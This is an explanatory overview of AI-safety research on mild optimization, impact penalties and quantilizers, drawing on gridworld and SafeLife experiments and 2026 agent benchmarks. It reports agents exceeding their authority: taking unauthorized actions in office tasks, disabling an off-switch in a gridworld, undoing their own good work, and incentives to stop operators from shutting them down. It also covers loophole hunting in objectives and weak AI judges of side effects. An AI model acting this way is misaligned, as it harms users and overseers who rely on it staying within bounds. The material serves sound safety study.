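### The Other-izer Problem

Yudkowsky calls the wider search for a decision rule other than maximizing, satisficing and the other known but unsatisfactory rules the Other-izer Problem. According to Arbital, the rule should make sense for an agent with limited computing power, be acceptable in something like a task-directed AI, and be at least reflectively consistent and preferably stable. A mild optimizer would need all this and an adjustable strength.

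Maximizing fails because no real agent can check every action, and satisficing fails for the reasons already given. The other rule Arbital considers is meliorizing, in which the agent keeps its current policy until it finds one with a higher expected utility. This suits a limited agent because it only has to compare two policies at a time. But the rule has no stopping point, so an agent with enough time can push its objective as far as a maximizer would. The rule is probably also unstable, because becoming a maximizer may well have a higher expected utility than remaining a meliorizer.

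Yudkowsky saw some progress in Taylor's quantilizers, which don't accept becoming a maximizer as readily as satisficers do.

Yudkowsky had two reasons for preferring the study of idealized agents to experiments. One is that, in his view, people who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are still confused about what the problem is. *Unbounded analysis* illustrates this with the history of computer chess. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because a player's next move doesn't follow necessarily from the position. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. No computer could run it, and another 47 years passed before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what work a chess program had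 to do.

His other reason was that the worst failures were hard to reproduce with the algorithms of the time. A later comment on the page points out that "current" there refers to algorithms from a decade ago, and that nobody can still make the claim with confidence.

Yudkowsky also describes how idealized analysis goes wrong. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes take longer to find. The analysis can also assume away the difficult part. For example, an agent that could simulate its successor exactly could easily tell whether the successor was mild. But an exact simulation requires the agent to be larger than its successor, so this solution doesn't work for an agent that builds something as capable as itself.

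Taylor and colleagues' suggestion of buggy Atari-style games conflicts with this approach less than it first appears to. Researchers can see whether a player hunts for loopholes by watching it play such games. Yudkowsky's doubts about experiments concern different requirements, those on self-modification and on building other optimizers.

### Later lists and formal versions

Yudkowsky published a much longer list in 2022, as part of a work of fiction. The forum post *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the list. A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Dath ilan is a fictional civilization whose experts have worked out how they would build a limited AI if they ever had to do it in a hurry. Their list has more than a dozen principles, including low impact, a preference for familiar means, and off switches in everything the system builds.

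The principles include mild optimization in a stricter form than before. At every step of its thinking, each part of the system may look only for an adequate solution to a problem, not the best one. This restriction covers problems whose model the system learned, but not small formal problems that the programmers fully specified in advance. The distinction is sensible because a proxy in a learned model can be wrong at the extremes without anyone having noticed.

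The list also addresses some of the satisficer's problems. The designers must tell the system that a 99.9% chance of success is as good as 99.99%. Scores must run from 0 to 1, with ordinary outcomes covering most of that range. The system should ignore possibilities less likely than about one in a million, which would rule out the paperclip gamble with odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If such a possibility still seems important to a plan, the system should raise an alarm.

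Under another principle, the component that checks plans for long-range effects may be somewhat more powerful than the planner, but its results may only trigger warnings. If the planner used those results to improve its plans, it would in effect be searching for plans that pass the check, including bad ones that pass by mistake.

The list does not include an adjustable dial, and it covers the requirement that mildness survive self-modification only indirectly. The closest item is the rule about off switches, which is meant to prevent an enchanted broom with an off switch from animating other brooms without them. The whole list is informal, and according to the account of low impact, that idea is much easier to name than to put into mathematics.

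*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal list of requirements. The agent's score is a weighted sum of five parts: deferring to humans, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The task reward is bounded, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh a breach of safety. For example, if the task reward lies between −B and B, the weight on truthfulness must exceed half the weight on low impact plus B times the weight on the task. Any policy that involves lying would then score higher without the lies.

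The paper proves that an agent with weights like these is corrigible in a one-round game in which a human who sees only part of the situation may switch it off. A weaker guarantee, which limits the probability of a violation, extends to agents that create other agents.

But the resulting agent isn't mild, because once the four safety parts are at their best values, it maximizes the task reward. That search can then exploit any flaws in the definitions of deference, truthfulness and the rest, which is what the requirement about loopholes is supposed to prevent. One example in the proof is that even a truthful message can leave out crucial information. The low-impact part is meant to cover that gap, so its definition has to withstand the search as well.

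*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) removes maximizing from the task itself. The user chooses several quantities to track and a set of acceptable expected totals. For example, a user who wants ten pieces of fruit for at most ten euros in total would accept any mix of oranges and apples that meets both conditions.

Before each action, the agent works out which expected totals it could still reach. It then chooses an action, at random if necessary, so that the average over its choices falls inside the acceptable set. Suppose the order is for exactly 10 oranges, and the agent can reach expected totals of 0 to 8 after one first action and 12 to 20 after another. It can take each action half the time, aiming for 8 after the first and 12 after the second, for an average of 10. It then repeats the process with 8 or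 12 as its new target.

Dima and colleagues prove that this meets any achievable target, and the computation needed to prepare for a task grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. That satisfies the requirements on task success and limited computing power, but only in finite environments that the agent knows completely and in which it never returns to an earlier state.

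The guarantee also concerns averages, so an agent that paints no cars half the time and two cars the other half meets a target of one. Many plans will usually meet the target, and some can be drastic. Dima and colleagues steer the agent's choice among them toward conservative actions, using safety criteria that they describe as heuristic.

### Can one system meet all seven?

Yudkowsky considers reflective stability the hardest of the requirements, yet it has some of the most developed mathematics. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them isn't motivated to change them. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance, with an action for every possible observation, to maximize expected utility. They assume the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on the agent's outward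 behavior and not on how it thinks.

The proof is that, for any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another in which it leaves itself unchanged but behaves as the rewritten agent would have. The two policies produce the same outward behavior, so in a fair world they are worth the same. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

This is a modest start for mild optimization. The theorem establishes that maximization is stable, but maximization is the rule designers want to replace. An agent with no strict preference for rewriting itself may also still be indifferent to doing so, which is how a satisficer loses its mildness.

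Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying too, because no real agent makes all its decisions in one calculation. They prove a stronger version for an agent that decides one case at a time, but that agent has to know how good its next choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. An agent with limited computing power can't generally do that, and they leave the realistic case open. They also doubt that a desirable property will usually tile in isolation, which suggests that proving mildness stable would require describing much of the rest of the agent.

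The requirement about other optimizers can't yet be stated precisely, because nobody has a measure of optimization. It also needs a rule for what counts as an optimizer. Yudkowsky observes that even a thermostat forces part of the world toward a particular state. If thermostats count, almost any useful plan would violate the requirement, but if they don't, an agent could add a great deal of optimizing through devices that each fall short of being an agent.

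Making mildness adjustable makes it harder to count the total optimization. Yudkowsky suggests that a system with a given degree of mildness might be allowed to build others with the same degree. But limiting each system separately doesn't cap their combined optimization. If ten helpers each pick the best of 1,024 options for a different part of a plan, each applies 10 bits of selection, and if the parts are independent, the whole plan reflects 100 bits. The limit would have to apply to the total, including optimization by any systems the helpers build.

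The ban on loophole hunting is even harder to state. A loophole is a plan that satisfies the objective in a way the designers didn't intend, so an exact definition would have to include what they intended. If they could write that down, they could put it in the objective and would need mildness much less. Proofs about this requirement therefore have to start elsewhere, such as from the assumption that some known pattern of behavior is reasonably safe.

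## How does limiting effort differ from limiting effects on the world?

Mildness limits how hard an agent searches for a plan, while low impact limits how much the plan changes the world. People easily confuse the two because either one, if it worked, would stop the car painter from filling galaxies with pink cars. One way to seek low impact is to penalize side effects, which requires an impact measure, a number for how much the agent's actions change the world. A mild optimizer should not hunt for loopholes in this penalty or in its other safety measures.

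| | Small effects | Large effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard search** | Paints the car, then uses every trick it can find to keep anything else from changing, including what the neighbors notice | Turns all reachable matter into pink cars |
| **Mild search** | Brushes paint onto the car, spills a little, and stops | Takes the first plan it thinks of, a pink paint that copies itself, and gives it no further thought |

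Searching hard for the plan with the smallest effects is less safe than it sounds, because the impact score is only a proxy for a plan's real effects. A disastrous plan that the measure wrongly rates as harmless is like the thin spike in Cross and colleagues' theorem. An agent that checks every plan for the lowest score will find such a plan, while one that stops at the first plan with a fairly low score probably won't.

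Conversely, a plan that takes little effort can still have ruinous effects. A system that knows how to make self-replicating paint may easily think of using it, so a short search doesn't rule out that plan. *Mild optimization* therefore calls for limits on both effort and effects, so that each can reduce the damage if the other fails.

### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent the utility function

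U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R is its impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They put a ceiling on u but none on R, so that the agent can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain on the task.

Impact here means the difference from a world in which the AI never turned on. To make that world possible, designers could send the AI's start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of the signal being blocked. The AI then compares the futures it expects if the signal gets through and if it doesn't.

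Comparing the world with the AI on to the world with it off atom by atom is useless, because every action eventually moves every atom a little. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, the impact measure R is the largest gap between the probability of any combination of values with the AI on and its probability with the AI off. The individual quantities don't have to matter to anyone, but the hope is that any plan for taking over the world would disturb some of them.

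Working with probabilities also avoids counting accidents that nobody could foresee. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the change in breakfast sways the vote and tips a very close election. The outcome matters a lot, but the AI couldn't have predicted it, so it shouldn't count as a high impact.

Getting useful work out of a low-impact agent is harder. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an asteroid heading for Earth, which a low-impact AI would not deflect. Their workaround uses two AIs, one to supply the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser and the other to supply the vertical. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so supplying the first has little impact. In reality both AIs are on, and the laser hits the asteroid. This stops working if the AIs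 can move around and discover each other.

### Measuring what the agent could still do

Later measures are based on which options an action closes off. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) divides the design of an impact penalty into two choices, a baseline state and a way of measuring deviation from it. The agent receives its task reward minus a weight times the deviation. With a suitable weight, an agent making an omelette still breaks eggs because the reward is large, but it walks around a vase because breaking it would save only a few steps.

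One simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But this measure reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead measures how much harder each possible state is to reach than it would be from the baseline, and averages this over all states. If a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and an action makes three of them permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.3.

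*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalize changes in how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a. The sums run over the auxiliary goals, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The idea is that an action that changes the agent's ability to pursue many arbitrary goals has probably damaged something people care about, even if nobody has told the agent what that is.

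Suppose the car painter has three auxiliary goals, and could get 10 points on each after doing nothing. Brushing paint onto the car uses some supplies, which lowers each attainable score to 9, a total change of 3 out of 30, or 0.1. Filling the garage with a fog of pink paint lowers them to 4, 6 and 8, a change of 12 out of 30, or 0.4. The fog is quicker, so it earns a task reward of 1.1 instead of 1.

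| Action | Task reward | Scaled penalty | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Brush | 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | **0.9** | −1 |
| Fog | 1.1 | 0.4 | **1.06** | 0.7 | −6.9 |

The agent picks the brush for any λ between about 0.33 and 10, so a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this may be unsafe, because the agent could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. That happens here if the fog earns 5 points, for example because it covers five cars and the objective counts each one. The agent then does nothing until λ falls to 12.5, when it releases the fog, and it doesn't choose the brush at any setting. Capping the task score prevents this particular jump.

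The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off could pursue almost any goal better by stopping them, and a formula that penalized only losses would not penalize it for doing so.

### Freezing the world and undoing good work

A natural baseline for measuring an agent's effects is the world as it was when the agent started, but this penalizes changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. They scaled the scores so that 1 means the desired behavior and 0 means interfering. The agent scored 0.8 with no penalty. With a penalty based on relative reachability or attainable utility, it scored 0 because it took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Arbital's page *low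 impact* describes the same incentive in a far more capable system, which spreads across galaxies to keep everything in the state it would have had without the AI.

Penalizing differences from a baseline world in which the agent never acted removes its reason to interfere, but gives it a reason to undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation. An agent with the standard form of relative reachability saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, scoring 0, while the unpenalized agent scored 0.98. Similarly, an AI that cured cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate where it would have been without the cure.

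*Stepwise* inaction, the baseline in Turner and colleagues' formula, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Agents with this baseline passed both tests, but doing nothing is sometimes the most dangerous choice. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, point out that an agent driving a car might decide that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Krakovna and colleagues add that if the car would crash were the agent to do nothing, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

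A better baseline doesn't help when the task itself is supposed to change people's lives. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that builds someone a house while keeping its impact low. Living there would affect the owner's career and the local economy, so the AI can improve its score by building the house and keeping the owner out. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting all effects caused by the house being finished, but that would also exempt a later collapse due to bad design. The *low impact* page objects that a similar exemption for the car painter would cover paint that keeps replicating after the car is pink. Separating acceptable effects from bad ones requires knowing what people value, and impact measures were attractive because they seemed not to require that knowledge.

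One commenter on the page would rather have the system learn which changes people consider important. A system that had learned only the idea of a "big change" could treat every big change as possibly important, and should do at least as well as one with a built-in impact measure. The page's author replies that such a system may flag too many actions for people to check. Ten people who each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day can review 440 items, so they would miss a catastrophic action that the system ranks as the thousandth most worrying. How often that would happen depends on how well the system ranks its warnings. Researchers could measure this for a given system, but not for the more capable ones that worry the author most.

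### From gridworlds to the Game of Life

The early experiments used gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves one square at a time. In a test from DeepMind's 2017 *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 runs. An agent with no penalty scored 0, as did one penalized only for making the baseline unreachable. Penalties based on relative reachability and attainable utility both brought the score close to 1. For each penalty, though, the researchers chose the weight that did best on a hidden score of what the designers wanted, and designers who had such a score for a real task wouldn't need the penalty.

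In 2019, Turner and colleagues compared methods for limiting side effects on five gridworlds, using 30 random auxiliary goals. Attainable utility preservation got the best outcome in all five when it planned ahead with a perfect model of the world. Relative reachability, with its original baseline and settings, disabled an off-switch in one world and undid its own rescue of a vase in another. Reaching the goal ended the round, which cut every auxiliary value to zero and made the scaled penalty exactly 1 before it was multiplied by its weight, λ. The goal was therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent never went there when λ was above 1.

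Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a harder test, on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells, but its reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. At the end, a side-effect score measures how much the green cells differ from how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing. Agents trained only on reward were "performant but not safe".

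In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal that a neural network derived from random exploration. They compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
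|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 39% | 11% higher |

The attainable-utility penalty reduced side effects on all four tasks, and on two of them the agent also earned more reward. But on the three tasks where nothing changed at random, a crude penalty for any cell that differed from the start prevented side effects about as well or better, though it usually reduced reward. The crude penalty failed on the fourth task, which had random growth, and the agent usually earned no reward. When the weight of the attainable-utility penalty was high enough, the agent trained with it stopped moving. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, so these figures don't show how well the method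 works in unfamiliar places.

### Side effects in language-model agents

By 2026 researchers were measuring side effects in language models that act through email, calendars and code. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks with built-in traps, such as an ambiguous request or a chance to do more than the user asked. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent took an unauthorized action, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the trap was an ambiguous request and averaged 8.4% for the other traps. Even among successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) found a much wider gap between success and safety among coding agents, which completed over 95% of tasks on average but only 37% without causing harm. Its tasks were curated, so its rate is not an estimate for everyday work.

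An agent can write to the wrong calendar entry without any clever search. Many such failures seem to come from too little effort rather than too much, and telling the agent to try less hard could make them worse, since checking which entry the user meant takes effort.

Automated oversight of side effects is still poor. *AgentHorizon* (2026) had AI judges classify the mistakes of agents that operate computers. The best judge correctly labeled 24.1% of 232 bad side effects, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. In some of the missed cases, the judge may have seen a problem but put it in the wrong category. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, adjusting the penalty's weight after each action to hold the rate of violations near a chosen target.

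### Can one property supply the other?

The weight on an impact penalty looks much like a mildness setting, since turning it up makes the agent do less. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a post that presents attainable utility preservation, describes an agent that should "optimize the environment some" without turning the universe into a paperclip factory. The comparison is partly right, because extreme plans usually need money, computers or influence. Acquiring them changes what the agent can do, so the penalty counts against such plans.

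But the agent still maximizes, and the weight λ just changes *what* it maximizes. Suppose the car painter finds a quick-drying paint that poisons the neighbors but leaves all three of its auxiliary values at 10. This plan earns 1 for the task and incurs no penalty, so it scores 1 at any λ. With λ at 0.1, the agent still prefers the fog, which scores 1.06. When the designers raise λ to 1 to rule out the fog, the agent switches to the poisonous paint, because the brush now scores only 0.9, and raising λ further widens the gap between the two.

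An impact budget comes closer to mildness. If the painter may use any plan with a scaled penalty of up to 0.2, it can use the brush and has no reason to reduce its impact further. This weakens the incentive to exploit errors in the impact measure. However, the agent is still not mild about its task. It maximizes task reward within the budget, so it has a reason to look for plans, like the fog, that the measure mistakenly scores below 0.2.

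A mild agent might have small effects even without an explicit limit on them, because ordinary plans mostly have ordinary consequences. Krakovna and colleagues say that picking at random from the better actions, as Taylor's quantilizer does, helps to prevent side effects but gives no way to quantify them. An operator who wants a warning before a large change would still need an impact measure.

A limit on effects can also be part of the agent's goals, while a limit on effort is part of how the agent searches, and this difference matters when the agent builds a successor. According to the *low impact* page, an impact penalty in the agent's goals raises no obvious stability problem beyond one puzzle about backups, because the agent should want its successors to have little impact too. The agent has no such reason to preserve a limit on its search. Armstrong and Levinstein are less confident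 about the penalty, R, because the AI calculates it with its own probability estimates, so rewriting the part that makes those estimates could change what the penalty means.

Armstrong also discovered a puzzle about backups. Suppose two AIs have the same task, and each would take over if the other did nothing. Each calculates that its own impact is close to zero because the job would get done without it, no matter how much the two change the world together. A single agent could create the same situation by building its own backup.

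## Does choosing at random among good actions solve the problem?

Choosing at random among good actions solves part of the problem. Taylor's quantilizer draws its actions from a base distribution that the designers consider reasonably safe, such as what a human would do in the same position. The harm a quantilizer can do through gaps in its objective is provably limited, even if nobody knows where the gaps are. But the limit depends on how safe the base distribution is, and it weakens when the agent makes many choices.

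### How a quantilizer works

The designers supply an objective, a base distribution γ and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The agent then follows four steps.

1. It works out the expected score of each action.
2. It sorts the actions from best to worst.
3. It goes down the list, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, only the part that fits counts.
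4. It picks one of the actions it has counted at random, in proportion to their counted probabilities.

Suppose a human painter would choose among five plans with the probabilities in the table. The plan that uses self-copying paint would be a disaster, but it gets the highest score because the objective covers only whether a car ends up pink.

| Plan | Score | Human | 0.1-quantilizer | 0.01-quantilizer |
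|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying paint | 0.9999 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Spray booth | 0.99 | 4.9999% | 49.999% | 99.99% |
| Two coats by brush | 0.97 | 15% | 50% | 0 |
| One coat by brush | 0.90 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average score** | | **0.645** | **0.98** | **0.99** |

A maximizer would release the self-copying paint every time. The 0.1-quantilizer releases it once in 100,000 times and still scores far better than the human. Lowering q to 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the average score but makes the disaster ten times as likely. With q at 1, the agent imitates the human, and with q at one in a million, it always releases the paint.

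### Where the guarantee comes from

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the objective leaves out. It can be zero or any positive number, and nobody has to know what it is. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. The last step of the algorithm divides an action's counted probability by q, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. It follows that

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a) / q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

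The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side is 1/q times the base distribution's expected hidden cost. If a human would pick a disastrous plan once in a million times, a 0.01-quantilizer picks it at most once in 10,000 times, however badly the designers wrote the objective. The painter example reaches this limit because the disastrous plan has the highest score. If it had a low score, the quantilizer would never pick it.

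Taylor also proved that no rule with the same cost guarantee can score higher. Suppose some rule picks an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If all of the hidden cost lay in that one action, the rule's expected cost would exceed the limit. So any rule with the guarantee has to keep every action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score possible under those caps, because it gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

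Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that an agent that maximizes its score plus a bonus for choosing something typical of humans lacks quantilization's guarantee. Such an agent takes the same action every time. If a human would take that exact action once in a billion times, the agent can cause a billion times as much hidden harm as the human.

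Exact actions often are that rare, since there may be a billion slightly different ways to move a brush. If a human is equally likely to use any of them, they all earn the same bonus, and the agent is back to maximizing its score. If the possible actions form a continuum, the hidden cost has no limit at all. Carey knew of no published method for combining imitation with reinforcement learning that wasn't some variation on a weighted sum of this kind. (The KL penalty on language models, which grows as a model's whole distribution of outputs drifts from a reference model's, is a different case.)

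### Hidden benefits

Taylor's guarantee assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. Carey dropped this assumption, so the true value of an action is its score plus a hidden part that can be positive or negative. The human demonstrations must be adequate, meaning that their hidden part averages no worse than −k for some number k. The idea is that a teacher may forget to mention many things in the objective, but shouldn't often make the mistakes that the objective leaves out.

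The best strategy in the worst case then depends on what the hidden part can be.

| Hidden part of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Unlimited harm, limited benefit | Quantilizing |
| Limited harm, unlimited benefit | Maximizing or imitating |
| Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Imitating |

Suppose any action's true value can fall short of its score by at most c, and human actions fall short by at most k on average. A maximizer is then guaranteed at least the highest available score minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed at least the average human score minus k, on average. No mixture of the two can guarantee more than the better of them, so quantilizing has no advantage.

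Hidden benefits can mask hidden harms in the demonstrations. Suppose the hidden part of a plan's value is never more than 0.05 and averages −0.001 across human painters' plans. If 90% of the plans have the full hidden benefit of 0.05, the other 10% would average −0.46. Those 10% might also have the highest scores. A 0.1-quantilizer would then choose only from them and lose 0.46 on average. Without hidden benefits, it could lose at most 0.01 on average.

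Whether the quantilizer's guarantee applies depends on the task. For painting a car, it seems reasonable to assume that the objective includes most of the good a plan can do. That assumption seems unreasonable for a general-purpose system whose actions have effects far into the future, because those effects could be enormously good as well as enormously bad. Only imitation has a guarantee there, but an imitator is no better than the people it copies.

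### A base distribution that is both safe and competent

Random motor commands make a poor base distribution for a coffee-making robot, because nearly all of them just make it twitch. The designers would need an extremely small q to get any coffee, and 1/q would then be so large that the guarantee would be useless. The commands people give when steering the robot with a joystick make a much better base distribution. If those people make coffee half of the time, a 0.25-quantilizer should make it nearly every time, while at most quadrupling the rate of hidden disasters.

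For most tasks, the designers would have to learn the base distribution from human behavior, and a very good model may predict what a person will do with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A worse model would predict a wider range of actions, but some of that range would come from the model's mistakes rather than from human behavior.

One suggested fix is to vary the circumstances given to the model of humans, such as the order of the options or the temperature of the room. Most of the added variety should be harmless, but some circumstances matter to the decision, as temperature does when choosing whether to wear a jacket. Another suggestion is to replace the model of humans with a base distribution that makes actions more probable the lower their attainable-utility penalty, which is a measure of impact. The base distribution would then inherit any errors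 in that measure.

The designers also have to check that the base distribution is safe. To be 95% confident that people choose a disastrous plan less than once in a million times, they would need to see about three million independent choices without a disaster. They would also have to be able to recognize a disaster, including one that takes years to unfold.

If the proxy is bad enough, the plans with high scores may all be harmful, and choosing among them at random doesn't help, even with a safe base distribution. In better cases, good, safe plans rank near the top and harmful ones at the very top, so q has to be small enough to exclude mediocre plans and large enough to include the safe ones. The designers could make this easier by setting up the task so that a safe plan is available. If they want a paperclip, for example, they can leave wire and simple tools within the robot's reach.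 There will probably be many similar plans that are also safe and score well.

### Many choices in a row

A 0.01-quantilizer that faces the painter's choice 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of releasing the self-copying paint at least once, compared with about 1% for the human. The guarantee still holds, because the expected number of disasters is only 100 times the human's, but it offers little assurance for a system meant to run for years.

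The problem gets worse if the harm comes from a combination of choices. A human share trader might sell heavily on one day in ten, deciding independently each day. If heavy selling has the highest expected profit, a 0.1-quantilizer based on this trader's behavior that chooses afresh each morning will sell heavily every day. The human has only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so on six given days in a row. Such a run could crash the market even though each day's sale is ordinary. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

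The designers could instead apply the rule once, to a complete plan for all the days. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, but the agent gets much less done. Suppose a plan consists of 100 separate decisions, a human gets each one right 90% of the time, and the objective can identify the right choices. The best 1% of human plans get about 97 decisions right, so a 0.01-quantilizer choosing among whole plans would also get about 97 right. If it treated each decision separately, it would get all 100 right.

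Taylor's own analysis of repeated choices covers a series of independent games in which the hidden costs simply add up. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy extended the idea to sequences in which one action affects what the agent can do next. In this version, the world has a finite number of states, and the agent knows how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. Every state has a hidden penalty. The base distribution becomes a reference policy, meaning a complete rule for how to act in each state, and the designers know only that its average hidden penalty is at most some number η. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

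average reward − η × (largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's share of time in the state to the reference policy's share).

The largest ratio appears because, in the worst case, the whole hidden penalty is in the state that the agent visits most disproportionately relative to the reference policy. If a human painter leaves the garage full of fumes 1% of the time, a policy that does so 20% of the time has a ratio of at least 20 and loses at least 20η. An agent that maximizes this quantity won't drift into a state that the reference policy hardly ever reaches, even if each step toward it looks ordinary.

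Kosoy proved that, with the usual way of discounting future rewards, there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose at random. A computer can find this policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so planning for a quantilizer isn't fundamentally harder than planning for a maximizer. However, the agent needs a complete model of its world, and the hidden penalty has to depend on single states. To cover the share trader, the state would have to include a record of recent sales, and the number of states grows very quickly as the record gets longer.

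### When ordinary actions have very large consequences

A limit of 100 times the expected harm from human actions is reassuring only if that harm is tiny. If the operators of a power grid choose a plan that causes a blackout one time in 200, the theorem guarantees only that a 0.01-quantilizer will cause a blackout no more than half of the time. MIRI lists this as a known failure of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

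The difficulty also arises outside dangerous workplaces. An ordinary email can affect who meets whom, which can have large effects, good and bad, many years later. When a human sends the emails, these effects may roughly cancel out on average. A quantilizer changes how often each kind of email gets sent, and nothing ensures that the effects still cancel. This case is the last row of Carey's table, in which only imitation has a guarantee.

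### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with fewer bits?

One critic has argued that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximizer whose plan must fit in log₂(1/q) bits, or about 6.6 bits for a 0.01-quantilizer. MIRI's researchers had already found restricting an AI's outputs to be an unsatisfactory way to control it, so the critic considered quantilizers a failure too.

A maximizer with so few bits can match a quantilizer. In a long numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in every 100 will be in the top 1%, so the maximizer can usually name such a plan by giving its number, which takes about seven bits. A quantilizer can also match the maximizer. If the base distribution consists of random computer programs, any plan that can be written in n bits will turn up about once in 2ⁿ draws, so a quantilizer with a q slightly below 1/2ⁿ will do at least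 as well as the best n-bit plan.

The first half is correct. In the painter example, seven bits can pick out one of 128 plans. If all 128 come from what a human painter would do, the chance that the list contains the self-copying paint is about 1 in 7,800, close to the quantilizer's limit of 1 in 10,000. The maximizer is fairly safe here because the plans came from what a human painter would do, not because its message is short.

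The critic is right about quantilizers that draw on random programs. But the second half of the argument fails for those that draw on human behavior, because a plan that is easy to describe isn't necessarily one that people are likely to carry out. "Release the self-copying paint" is only four words, but if a human does it once in a million times, singling it out takes about 20 bits of selection.

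The two designs may also create different incentives. A maximizer restricted to seven bits of output has a reason to look for other ways to affect the world, such as interfering with the memory of the computer it runs on. Ranking a fixed set of plans and picking from the top does not create that incentive.

The number of bits, log₂(1/q), is still informative because it corresponds to optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense, relative to the base distribution (Gillen 2023, *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*). If that distribution describes human actions, a 0.001-quantilizer is very roughly as capable as the best one person in a thousand, though Gillen warns against trusting this comparison too far.

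### Building a maximizer

MIRI points out that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. A satisficer could build a maximizer, because doing so easily meets its threshold. A quantilizer could too, but the action's base probability limits how often, so it will build one at most 1/q times as often as a human would, however well the action scores.

This is an improvement, but it depends entirely on people rarely building maximizers. If one engineer in 20 would hand the job to a powerful optimizer, and doing so has the highest expected score, a 0.05-quantilizer will hand it over every time. The base distribution can also include people who write careless code that later turns into a maximizer.

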